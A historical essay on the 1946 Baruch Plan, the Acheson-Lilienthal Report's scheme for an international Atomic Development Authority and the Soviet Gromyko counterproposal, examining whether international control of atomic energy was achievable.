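# The Baruch Plan and whether international control of atomic energy was achievable

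## How did the atomic bomb become a subject of international negotiation?

The Baruch Plan was a US proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once the authority was working. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC), presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different plan, which began with a ban on atomic weapons. Neither government accepted the other's terms. The talks petered out in 1949, the year of the first Soviet bomb test. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 bombs, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021).

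The aim of these talks was what people in the 1940s called "international control", meaning binding international rules or an international body to govern atomic energy, or at least its dangerous parts. A few facts about how countries make bombs help explain why some people thought this was possible and why it was so hard to design.

### Fissionable material

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei, strikes a nucleus and breaks it into lighter pieces, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each fission causes on average at least one more, the chain reaction sustains itself. Fissionable material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain such a reaction in a bomb or a reactor. Uranium is the only natural substance that can do this, as Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues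 (1946) explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the American study better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Thorium, which is slightly more abundant, can help to make a nuclear explosive, but only if a fair amount of uranium is already available.

By 1945 competent physicists in many countries understood the principle of the atomic bomb but did not have the material to build one. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. A uranium bomb needs the rare, lighter form, uranium-235, which ordinary chemical processes cannot separate because the two forms are chemically alike. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, built huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee to separate them by their small difference in weight. At Hanford, in Washington state, it made a different bomb material,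 plutonium, by converting part of the uranium-238 in reactors and then extracting the plutonium chemically.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the official account that the American government released days after Hiroshima, shows how much work was involved. Physicists measured their progress by *k*, roughly the number of new fissions that follow from each fission. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. Impurities in the uranium absorb neutrons and lower *k*. With commercial uranium oxide, which contained 2 to 5 per cent of impurities, *k* was about 0.87. It rose to about 0.98 with a purer grade that arrived in May 1942, and to 1.007 in July with still purer oxide. Uranium metal was scarcer than oxide. Only a few grams of good metal existed at the end of 1941, and the first reactor, in Chicago, used about six tons. It sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and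 ten days later the team ran it at 200 watts.

Producing enough plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons took until the summer of 1945. Designing the weapon was also a serious problem, because small pieces of the material had to be pushed together fast enough to reach what Time's *Atomic Age*, a magazine summary of Smyth's account, called the "critical size", above which the material explodes without any detonator. But even a country with a good design cannot build a bomb without the material, which requires uranium ore, large factories and years of work. Anyone who wanted to control the bomb could therefore try to control the ore and the factories.

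A peaceful atomic industry would need many of the same plants as a weapons programme. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can go on to enrich it for bombs. Barnard and colleagues described the two lines of development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If governments had merely promised not to build bombs, each would have kept the plants to build them, and its rivals would have had only its word to rely on. In 1945 no atomic power station existed, so the peaceful benefits were still mostly a hope. But the planners valued that hope enough to rule out the simplest solution, a ban on the whole technology.

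### From the Manhattan Project to Moscow

President Franklin Roosevelt committed the United States to building the bomb late in 1941. General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, directed the Manhattan Project from 1942, and Britain merged its own project into the American one as a junior partner. Neither government told the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, about the project. The Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, had a bomb project of his own. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr unsuccessfully urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to open talks with Moscow about the bomb.

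Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, recounts that the American government had begun deliberating on the subject by May 1945, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson led a committee that reported to Truman. On 11 June, a group of the bomb project's scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, completed what became known as the Franck Report. It concluded that the bomb could stay secret for no more than a few years and that an arms race was certain without effective international control, according to the conclusions reprinted in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*. The group wanted any decision about using the bomb to take this into account and, in a passage that Vaynman (2005) quotes, asked that national policy aim first at an agreement on control. They also proposed showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited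 area before any attack on Japan because, according to the Nuclear Museum, they thought this would make an agreement easier to reach. Franck took the report to Washington the next day.

Truman's government did not follow the advice. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July, which began a four-year American monopoly on the weapon. American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. In September Stimson, who was about to retire, argued for approaching the Soviet Union. In October Truman set out his atomic policy in a message to Congress and a speech in New York.

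The United States, Britain and Canada made the first joint commitment on 15 November 1945, when Truman read reporters a declaration he had agreed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders recognised that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They called for a United Nations commission to work out proposals. They offered to exchange basic science at once with any country that would do the same, but withheld the details of industrial production until there were enforceable safeguards against military use. They said this was because the military and industrial processes were largely the same.

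Two points in this declaration mattered later. The leaders admitted that no system of safeguards would by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression" from making bombs, so even at the start, the sponsors of international control did not claim it would be foolproof. The three governments would also keep their industrial knowledge until they were satisfied with the safeguards. This left the Soviet Union, which was not at the Washington meeting, in a weaker negotiating position.

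Officials in Washington were also less certain than the declaration suggests that no monopoly could last. Barnard and colleagues called this premise "perhaps the most controversial" of the reasons for seeking control. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two leading wartime science administrators, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. Groves put the Soviet Union about twenty years behind. The case for giving up the bomb depended heavily on which estimate was right, and in 1945 nobody could prove either. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came just over four years after the first American one.

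In mid-December, Truman's Secretary of State, James Byrnes, took the proposal to a meeting in Moscow with the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The Soviets placed atomic energy last on a long agenda. To Byrnes's surprise, they accepted most of the American text, according to the official Department of Energy history *Negotiating International Control*. Molotov's one major condition was that the new commission report to the UN Security Council, and Byrnes agreed.

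### The commission and the veto

Britain submitted the resolution on behalf of six governments: its own and those of the Soviet Union, the United States, France, China and Canada. On 24 January 1946 the delegates in London adopted it, and the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* became the first resolution in the organisation's history. The UN General Assembly's record of the vote shows 47 states in favour, none against and four not voting. The resolution instructed the UNAEC to make specific proposals for four things:

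- the exchange of basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
- control of atomic energy, as far as necessary to ensure that countries used it only for peaceful purposes;
- the removal of atomic weapons, and all other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
- safeguards, through inspection and other means, to protect states that kept the rules from those that broke or evaded them.

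The resolution takes these words almost unchanged from the November declaration, along with the requirement that the work proceed by stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. It omits the sentence in which Truman, Attlee and King suggested an order, with the exchange of scientists and information first and a survey of the world's raw materials second. Leaving the order open made the resolution easier to vote for, and it did not settle whether disarmament or controls should come first. The American and Soviet plans disagreed on this point five months later.

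Because the commission answered to the Security Council, its work was subject to the veto. In 1946 the Council had five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and six elected by the General Assembly (Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland). Decisions on anything beyond procedure needed seven votes and the agreement of all five permanent members, so any one of the five could block them. The Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. The Department of Energy's historians see the veto as the whole point of Molotov's condition, since it let the Soviet Union stop any action by the commission that it disliked.

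The UNAEC consisted of the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada, which had taken part in the wartime bomb project. The UN General Assembly's *Dix-septième séance plénière* (1946) records a complaint about this from the Philippine delegate, who asked what people would think if he made himself into a commission that reported to himself. He suggested giving the matter to the Security Council instead, with some help from Canada.

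No member had a veto inside the commission, which could adopt a report by majority. It did so in December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the report was only a recommendation, and the American delegation had told the Assembly's committee that the commission could not compel any state to act. The Soviet government could block a plan in the Security Council, and it could also decline to sign whatever treaty the plan required. Abolishing the veto would have removed only the first obstacle. Baruch's attack on the veto in June 1946 addressed a different problem, how to punish a state that had joined the system and then cheated.

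At first the mood was good. Byrnes told the Assembly that the United States had spent $2 billion in a race to save civilisation, and that the same race, if uncontrolled, might destroy it. The Soviet delegate hoped that "this noble move" would "achieve a fine and complete success," according to a New Zealand report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

The United States had no plan for the commission to consider when the Assembly voted. On 7 January, Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the question. The committee, which included Groves, Bush and Conant, handed the detailed work to five consultants on 23 January, the day before the vote. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations. Their physics expert was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los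 Alamos that designed the bomb.

### Why governments took the idea seriously

The proposal these men were about to make went well beyond ordinary diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that no other weapon of the 1940s prompted such plans at the diplomatic level, and that even the UN Charter did not bind states so tightly or reach so far into their territory. They give several reasons why the idea got a hearing. The destruction of two cities had convinced much of the public, and many officials, that the next great war would kill millions in the same way, while magazine writers and novelists promised cheap atomic electricity and new medicines. Ordinary politics had failed to prevent the catastrophic war that had just ended. Governments were also founding international institutions at a pace that would have seemed unrealistic ten years earlier. They had signed the Charter in June 1945, six weeks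 before Hiroshima, and Barnard and colleagues doubted that the new organisation could do its job at all if it did not deal with the bomb.

In November 1945 veterans of the Manhattan Project founded a federation to campaign for international control of atomic energy. It had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*. Early in 1946 they opened a headquarters in Washington to coordinate local groups at universities and laboratories. Most of the founders were in their twenties and thirties and disliked politics. *Newsweek* called them the "reluctant lobby", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*. The encyclopaedia entry *Federation of American Scientists* estimates that the wider movement included roughly 3,000 people and that about nine in ten Manhattan Project scientists supported the federation's mission.

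It is easy to overrate what the scientists achieved. Their clearest victory was domestic, the law of August 1946 that put the American programme under a civilian commission, and Congress weakened even that with amendments before passing it. Their strongest influence on international control probably came through Oppenheimer, whose ideas formed the core of the consultants' report. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe the wider support for control as "tenuous and cynical" in places, since some officials backed it for reasons other than wanting it to succeed. Nearly all of this evidence is American. It explains why Washington made an offer but reveals very little about how the offer looked from Moscow, where there was no free press and no scientists' lobby to push Stalin towards a deal.

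### This plan, or any plan

Asking whether international control of atomic energy was achievable raises two questions, which accounts of the Baruch Plan often conflate. The first is whether the Soviet Union could have accepted the plan Baruch presented in June 1946, with its penalties, stages and rule on the veto. The second is whether the American and Soviet governments could have accepted any agreement on atomic weapons in those years. The second question covers an approach to Stalin before Hiroshima, a smaller agreement that left most of the atomic industry under national control, and a plan of the same scope on different terms.

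If no agreement was possible, the Baruch Plan would have failed whatever its terms. But its failure does not prove that agreement was impossible, because Baruch may have offered terms that no Soviet government would sign when better ones were possible. Only in that case was 1946 a missed opportunity, meaning that the two sides failed to agree even though both would have been better off with some available agreement than with none. The text of the plan and the record of the UNAEC provide much of the evidence on whether the Soviets could have accepted Baruch's terms. Judging whether any agreement was possible requires evidence of what Truman and Stalin would have settled for, and of whether any system of control could have left both sides safe.

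## How would the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme have worked?

Most of the mechanisms in the Baruch Plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which five consultants, led by Lilienthal, finished on 16 March 1946 after just over seven weeks. The other four were Oppenheimer, Chester Barnard, who ran a telephone company, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. They visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and spent days questioning scientists, engineers and geologists. At first they disagreed widely and expected only to list several options with the strengths and limits of each, but they eventually recommended one plan. An international body would own and run every part of the atomic industry that could lead to a bomb, and the rest would be left to nations.

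### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants started from a simpler idea, which was to let each country build its own atomic industry, forbid it to make bombs and send inspectors to check. They concluded unanimously that this offered no prospect of security.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected relying on inspection alone, partly for technical reasons. A country could divert material at any stage between the mine and the bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage and understand each plant as well as its operators did. The technology was also changing, and inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A body that only inspected would do no research of its own to keep up.

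The inspectors themselves were another problem. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium as a gas, would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of preventing diversion. The inspectors, as foreigners, would question staff of every rank, keep track of where scientists and probably students worked, and see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that good scientists would take the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who joined Prohibition squads.

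The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave most weight to rivalry as a reason not to rely on inspection alone. If two hostile countries both make plutonium, each will fear that the other may break its promise not to use the plutonium in bombs. That fear gives each a motive to prepare in secret, which makes the other's fear more reasonable. Inspectors cannot remove the motive, and whenever they question what they see, they challenge a government's good faith.

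According to Wu, two members of Acheson's committee, Conant and Groves, thought the draft played down inspection too much. Lilienthal agreed to changes, but the tone on inspection stayed negative. Governments later built much the kind of system the consultants had rejected. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, points out that today's non-proliferation rules let states enrich uranium and extract plutonium, and rely on inspection to catch cheating. These rules are an imperfect test of the 1946 argument because they do not require the great powers to give up their own bombs.

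### Safe and dangerous activities

The main idea of Barnard and his fellow consultants was to change what counted as a violation. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the owner intends to do with the ore. If only an international agency may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". The same reasoning applied to a reactor or an enrichment plant.

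To apply this rule, the consultants had to decide which activities to forbid to nations. Making a bomb involves obtaining the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and quantity, and building the weapon. They called an activity dangerous if it accomplished any of these steps, or could with minor alterations.

| Activity | Classification | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
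| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The international agency only |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The international agency only |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | The international agency only |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The international agency only |
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Safe | Anyone |
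| Running small research reactors on treated fuel | Safe | Nations and private bodies, under licence |
| Running power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts on treated fuel | Safe, though "more marginal" | Nations and private bodies, under licence and with regular visits |

The "treated" fuel was material that the agency had made unsuitable for bombs, and the case for letting nations run reactors depended on it.

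Giving the agency a complete monopoly would have been simpler to enforce. In a chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants argued that a monopoly would be hard to live under because it would upset industrial practice in the United States and elsewhere, and that over time the scheme might lose support because of the irritation.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report named its proposed agency the Atomic Development Authority. A treaty would create it under the United Nations, with staff from many countries, and a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as committees of Congress oversee American agencies. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, operate the mines and refineries, and run plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Although it was meant to abolish atomic explosives, it would also study them,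 because the consultants thought that only the best-informed organisation in the field could tell when a new discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. They also hoped that research would attract scientists who would not join a police force.

### From the mine to the power station

The consultants planned large-scale inspection only at the first stage, uranium mining. The Authority's geologists would have the right to survey any region and to return when knowledge improved. Rich deposits occur only under special geological conditions, so the consultants hoped that the area to be searched would shrink with time. A government would break the rules simply by opening its own mine, but someone would have to find the mine to detect the violation. Baruch's mining adviser, Fred Searls, doubted that anyone could manage all the sources. Wu notes that prospectors later found uranium in places where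 nobody had expected it in 1946.

The Authority's own staff would mine and refine the ore. It would keep accounts of the material to guard against small thefts, and it could decline to mine a deposit that was too hard to audit. A government with stolen ore would still be far from a bomb, because it would need a secret reactor or enrichment plant. Enrichment took enormous amounts of electricity. The Authority would produce power itself and license power stations, so it would have a fair idea of where a country's electricity was going.

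Next, the uranium would go into one of the Authority's reactors, where part of it would become plutonium, which a chemical plant would extract. This was the first stage that would produce material fit for a bomb, and the consultants thought these plants were perhaps the most dangerous of all. An employee might smuggle out some plutonium, so the Authority would make this harder by choosing plant designs that were easy to check and keeping its stocks small. The government of the country where the plant stood might also seize it, but everyone would notice.

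The Authority would then treat the plutonium to spoil it for weapons and lease it to a national power station. The Authority would still own the plutonium, and the lease would give its engineers the right to enter the station. They would approve the reactor's design beforehand and make sure it had no place to insert fresh uranium or thorium, which could be turned into new bomb material. They would visit often, partly to give the operators technical help. A government that wanted this fuel for bombs would have to shut down the reactor, remove radioactive waste from the fuel, reverse the treatment and build a weapons plant. Barnard and colleagues estimated that, for one power reactor, this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs.

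If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government to let inspectors in. The consultants did not say what would follow if the government refused. They relied more on their belief that a secret programme running from mine to bomb, on a scale large enough to matter, "should be impossible to hide."

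The Authority would have generated about half of all atomic electricity, leaving nations the other half, because every kilowatt from a licensed station required about one more from the Authority's reactors, which made the fuel. The Authority could hand over its electricity to the host country at the plant, and the host would decide how to distribute it. Countries could bid for the licensed stations, and those without cheap coal, oil or water power would presumably bid most. But none of these stations could open for several years, because the Authority would first have to build up a stock of fuel.

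### Seizure and the balance of plants

The Authority would have no army. Barnard and colleagues thought a United Nations guard at its plants could be little more than a token, since the host country could always overpower it. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country held a dangerous share. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs.

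In the chapter on the Authority's policies, which Atomic Archive also reproduces, the consultants estimated that a seizure would give "a year or more" of warning before the offender could make enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on a war. The estimate assumed that the Authority had spread its plants widely, kept its stocks of bomb material low and treated as much of the material as possible. It was also for a militarily important number of bombs, not for the first one. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that plutonium or highly enriched uranium can go into a finished device within days or even hours. A government that had secretly built everything except the core, and then seized a plant with usable material, might therefore have had its first bomb long before the year was up.

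The warning would also be useful only if other countries acted on it. The consultants wrote of "appropriate action", which nations could take alone or together, and they said elsewhere that the United States would have time to take over the plants on its soil and prepare for atomic war. Nuclear Policy 101 interprets this as a system that depended on other states' willingness to fight. At the least, a country that cheated would start an arms race with a modest lead. The consultants hoped this lead would be too small to tempt anyone.

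A balance of plants meant building dangerous plants outside the United States, presumably including some in the Soviet Union. The consultants acknowledged that with all the American plants in American hands, other nations had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. Those nations could feel safer only when the Authority ran similar plants within their borders. On paper this was a large offer to the Soviet government, which had no such plants in 1946, though it would have had to accept an international staff to run them. The treaty was to settle how many plants each country would get. Wu reports that in 1947 the UNAEC also decided that the Authority should not settle the distribution, because it affected world security.

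### Denaturing

Denaturing was supposed to make fuel safe by mixing the explosive form, or isotope, of an element with another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Separating the two again takes a plant of the Oak Ridge type, though a smaller one. Barnard and colleagues wrote that no known method could make an effective bomb from denatured material without first removing the denaturant. They doubted that anyone would find a bomb design that could use the material as it was, and thought that doing so would be impossible without a very large scientific effort, but they admitted that such a design was possible in principle.

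The public noticed the claim more than its qualification. The report came out on 28 March, and Time called the statement on denaturing its "heart & soul". Groves then called together leading bomb scientists, and twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed a clarification. It appeared in a press release of 9 April, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They explained that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. For some materials it would only weaken the explosion, though by a large factor. A country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough fuel for a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, some months might be enough, so it would be unwise to count on even a year unless there was good reason to believe that no such plants existed.

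Denaturing turned out to be even less useful than this suggests, for different reasons in uranium and plutonium. Uranium-235 diluted with uranium-238 does not explode, but a country can enrich it again, with much of the work already done. A reactor that burns such fuel also turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium was the worse problem. Its denaturants, the isotopes plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, give off heat and stray neutrons, and in a design like the Nagasaki bomb the neutrons can set off the chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. According to Nuclear Policy 101, designers had thought of ways round this, such as hollow cores, before the first test in 1945, and American tests proved these designs in the late 1940s. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors can produce an explosion equivalent to several thousand tons of TNT or more. Twenty-five years after the negotiations,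 Wu wrote that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice.

The scheme could still have worked technically despite the mistake about denaturing, because the consultants said from the start that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. But if denaturing did not work, power stations would have to be classed as dangerous, and the Authority would own nearly all of the industry that governments wanted. This was close to the complete monopoly that the consultants had rejected as politically intolerable, so the mistake made the plan harder to accept.

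### What the United States would hand over

The United States held nearly everything that the Authority would need. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee outlined four steps in which Washington could share what it knew:

1. During the negotiations, it would reveal what other governments needed to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When the Authority came into being, it would hand over most of the remaining science, but neither industrial know-how nor the design of the bomb.
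3. When the Authority was ready to run plants, it would provide the industrial know-how.
4. When the Authority was ready to take over research on explosives, it would explain how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated that the first step risked saving up to a year for a country otherwise able to arm itself within five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could move that fast. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later, without any international agreement.

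Control of physical things would also pass in steps, from raw materials to production plants and then to explosives. The consultants insisted only that raw materials come first, because nothing else in the plan would work without control of them. The treaty might, for example, require the Authority to certify that it had satisfactory control of raw materials before it took on certain other functions. The consultants left the rest of the order to negotiation because they thought it might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. They also reassured American readers that if the effort collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its plants and would be in a favourable position. Other governments could also read this reassurance, and whether any order could have been fair to both sides became a separate dispute.

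The plan's largest gap was that it set no date for the United States to stop making bombs or give up the ones it had. The committee wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop production when it proposed the plan, or when the Authority opened. It would have to stop "at some stage", and the American government would decide when. The consultants wrote that the transfer or end of the existing stockpile would need careful scheduling, but gave no date. By contrast, the report explained in some detail when the Soviet Union would have to admit geologists.

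The consultants described the danger signals at length, but did not say who would declare a violation, what penalty would follow or whether a permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Baruch later added penalties that no veto could block. The consultants also left smaller questions open, such as how to pay countries for their uranium and what to charge for electricity. They called their work "a place to begin", and Byrnes published it for discussion without adopting it as policy, but it left open the points on which the two governments were most likely to disagree.

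### What Oppenheimer said the plan was for

Oppenheimer (1948), writing when the talks were going nowhere, described in *International Control of Atomic Energy* what he and others close to the project had hoped for in 1945. Public discussion had dwelt on how terrible the weapon was, but he thought post-war politics should have counted for more. As he saw it, peace required the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate far more closely than they ever had, and atomic energy looked like a good place to start. The science was international by tradition, no country had yet built up its own habits of control, and the work would go better if nations shared it.

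The prevalent view, he wrote, was that cooperation would require the Soviet Union to reverse its past policy and even give up parts of its political theory. The planners saw the bomb as a chance "to cause a decisive change in the whole trend of Soviet policy". On this account, openness was a goal in itself as well as a way to catch cheating. That made the plan far more demanding than a weapons ban, because it required a secretive police state to become less secretive.

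The plan's sponsors did not all share this aim. Wu records that when John McCloy, another committee member, suggested using the plan to open up Soviet society, Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think talks on atomic energy could resolve the basic quarrel between the two countries. Oppenheimer also wrote his account after the quarrel had hardened, and he presented it as only a rough record of what people had thought in 1945. It is good evidence of his own hopes but weaker evidence of what the other four consultants believed they were signing.

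Oppenheimer blamed the failure chiefly on Soviet non-cooperation, but he also criticized American policy. He thought the planners had overrated the appeal of peaceful atomic energy, which could not soon help people who were hungry and homeless. In his view, Washington had focused on working out its own policy and done too little to influence Moscow's. It had sent the matter to a United Nations commission, when only heads of state and their closest advisers could have dealt with it properly. It had also asked for trust on atomic energy while its policy elsewhere assumed conflict, and it had been reluctant to give up the bomb's advantage. Even so, he saw little evidence that a quicker, clearer or more generous American approach would have worked. He wrote that only a historian with free access to Soviet thinking and decisions could begin to answer that question.

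## What did Baruch change, and what did the Soviet Union offer instead?

When Byrnes published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March 1946, the United States still had to decide what to propose at the UNAEC. Truman chose Baruch, who was 75 and had advised presidents of both parties, to present a plan. Baruch kept most of the report's plan, but he added penalties that no country could veto and reduced the Authority's control over uranium mines. The Soviet government instead proposed a ban on atomic weapons and left the system of international control to be worked out later.

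### Why Truman chose Baruch

Some people thought Baruch unqualified for the job, but Congress trusted him, and Truman needed its support. In early 1946 members of Congress were still arguing over who should run the American atomic programme, and many did not want to release information about it. Wu concludes that the administration apparently hoped Baruch would give it more freedom to negotiate. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, before he had a plan to present, Baruch promised in writing that the United States would not sign a treaty or disclose anything without safeguards, and would not enter any agreement without the consent of Congress.

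Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because he thought he would be a "messenger boy" for its authors if people took it for official policy. He was inclined to draft his own proposal. Talks with Truman and Byrnes satisfied him that his views would count, although he and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power he had.

Baruch's team included two bankers, John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, and the mining engineer Fred Searls. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on as advisers. They declined, partly so that they could oppose him in public if they disagreed with his policy. Hancock did not want the consultants to continue even under the State Department, because he thought scientists carried the rigidity of their own field into politics and negotiation. The two groups met Baruch's team several times that spring, but the people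 who had designed the scheme did not take part in negotiating it.

Baruch took more care with the Senate. According to a press caption in the Truman Library (1946), he showed senators his plan in a secret session on 12 June, and they assured him that Congress would support it. Eight days later, when a reporter asked about the Soviet counterproposal, Truman replied that he endorsed Baruch's plan, "including all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library transcript).

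### Penalties and the veto

Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946 dealt with a question that the consultants had left open, which was what would happen to a country that broke the rules. Historians at the Department of Energy write that the consultants had kept silent about enforcement on purpose, because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch thought this silence would deceive the public. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties for five offences:

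- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

Baruch did not specify the penalties, so a government could not tell from his speech whether seizing a reactor would bring trade sanctions, criminal trials or war. He said the penalties could be as serious "as the nations may wish" and should be as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, on the principles that the four victorious powers were applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

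The veto allowed each permanent member of the Security Council to block its own punishment. Baruch proposed that no veto should protect a country that broke its promise not to develop or use atomic energy for destructive purposes. He said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected this problem. He argued that a long debate in the Council could use up the warning time the scheme was supposed to provide. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. It is disputed whether abolishing the veto would have made punishment any more likely.

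Baruch was clearer than the consultants about when the United States would give up its bombs, though he set no date either. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of its existing ones as the treaty directed, once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up the punishments. The offer was subject to American "constitutional processes", so the Senate would have to approve it. The Authority would take control in stages defined by the treaty.

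One passage could have made a Soviet reader doubt that this moment would ever come. Baruch said that before a country gave up "any winning weapons" it needed a guarantee of safety against biological weapons and gas as well, and perhaps against war itself. He left this out of the plan's numbered terms and may have meant it only as a hope.

### Mines and the survey of uranium

Baruch's other main change concerned uranium mines. The consultants had wanted the Authority to run all of the world's uranium mines, but mining companies lobbied Baruch against this. One executive told him that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. Hancock thought international ownership violated the rights of private enterprise. He also pointed out that uranium could be a by-product of mines that a country's economy depended on, and that no such country would hand them over.

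Baruch therefore told the consultants that he preferred to license private mines, and he suggested the vaguer word "dominion" for the Authority's relationship to the ore. In the speech he said that the form of control would depend on the geology and economics of each deposit, and that the system, once in place, should interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. On 5 July the American delegation submitted a memorandum that gave the Authority "complete and absolute ownership" of all the uranium and thorium that mines produced. Companies and governments could keep running mines under the Authority's control, but they would not own the ore they extracted.

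Letting others mine uranium under licence weakened the consultants' best idea, that any mine outside the Authority's hands would be a violation in itself, because inspectors would have to check that each licensed mine was delivering all of its ore. Hancock accepted this and said he preferred more inspection to international ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard. Hancock disagreed, and they left the matter unresolved. Acheson turned out to be right about inspection, but Gromyko also rejected international ownership, which he called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

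The survey of raw materials was a smaller change, since the consultants had already insisted that control of raw materials come first. Baruch made gathering complete information about the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's earliest tasks, and added that nobody could make fair plans for mining and distributing them until everyone knew where the deposits were. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists early in the process, while the United States still had its bombs.

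Baruch left most of the rest of the scheme unchanged. The Authority would still manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, hold a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, and spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. He was more cautious than the consultants about denaturing, which he said the public had overrated, and he offered nations a part in producing atomic power only "to some extent". He also asked that the Authority's staff be guaranteed freedom of access. The Department of Energy's historians count enforcement as his one major change, which is fair judging by what the two governments argued about most. But the change to mining also mattered, because it moved the plan back towards the inspection that the consultants had hoped to avoid.

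### The Gromyko Plan

Gromyko replied at the commission's second meeting, on 19 June, with two proposals. One was a three-page treaty, which the United Nations catalogued as *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). He quoted its terms again two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Countries that signed would promise not to use atomic weapons in any circumstances, and not to make or store them. Within three months of the treaty's taking effect, they would destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished. The treaty would make any violation a most serious crime against humanity, and within six months each country would pass laws to punish violators severely.

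Under the Soviet proposal, the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to destroy them three months before the deadline for other countries to pass laws punishing violations. No international inspectors would have been at work. The Soviet Union would have given up the right to build a bomb, but the treaty's only penalty depended on the Soviet state prosecuting people for carrying out its own policy.

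Gromyko's other paper, the *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), called for two committees. One would recommend ways to exchange scientific information. The other would study how to enforce the ban, including through sanctions. Gromyko thus accepted that some form of control would follow, but he did not describe it. He also opposed weakening the rule that the great powers must agree in the Security Council.

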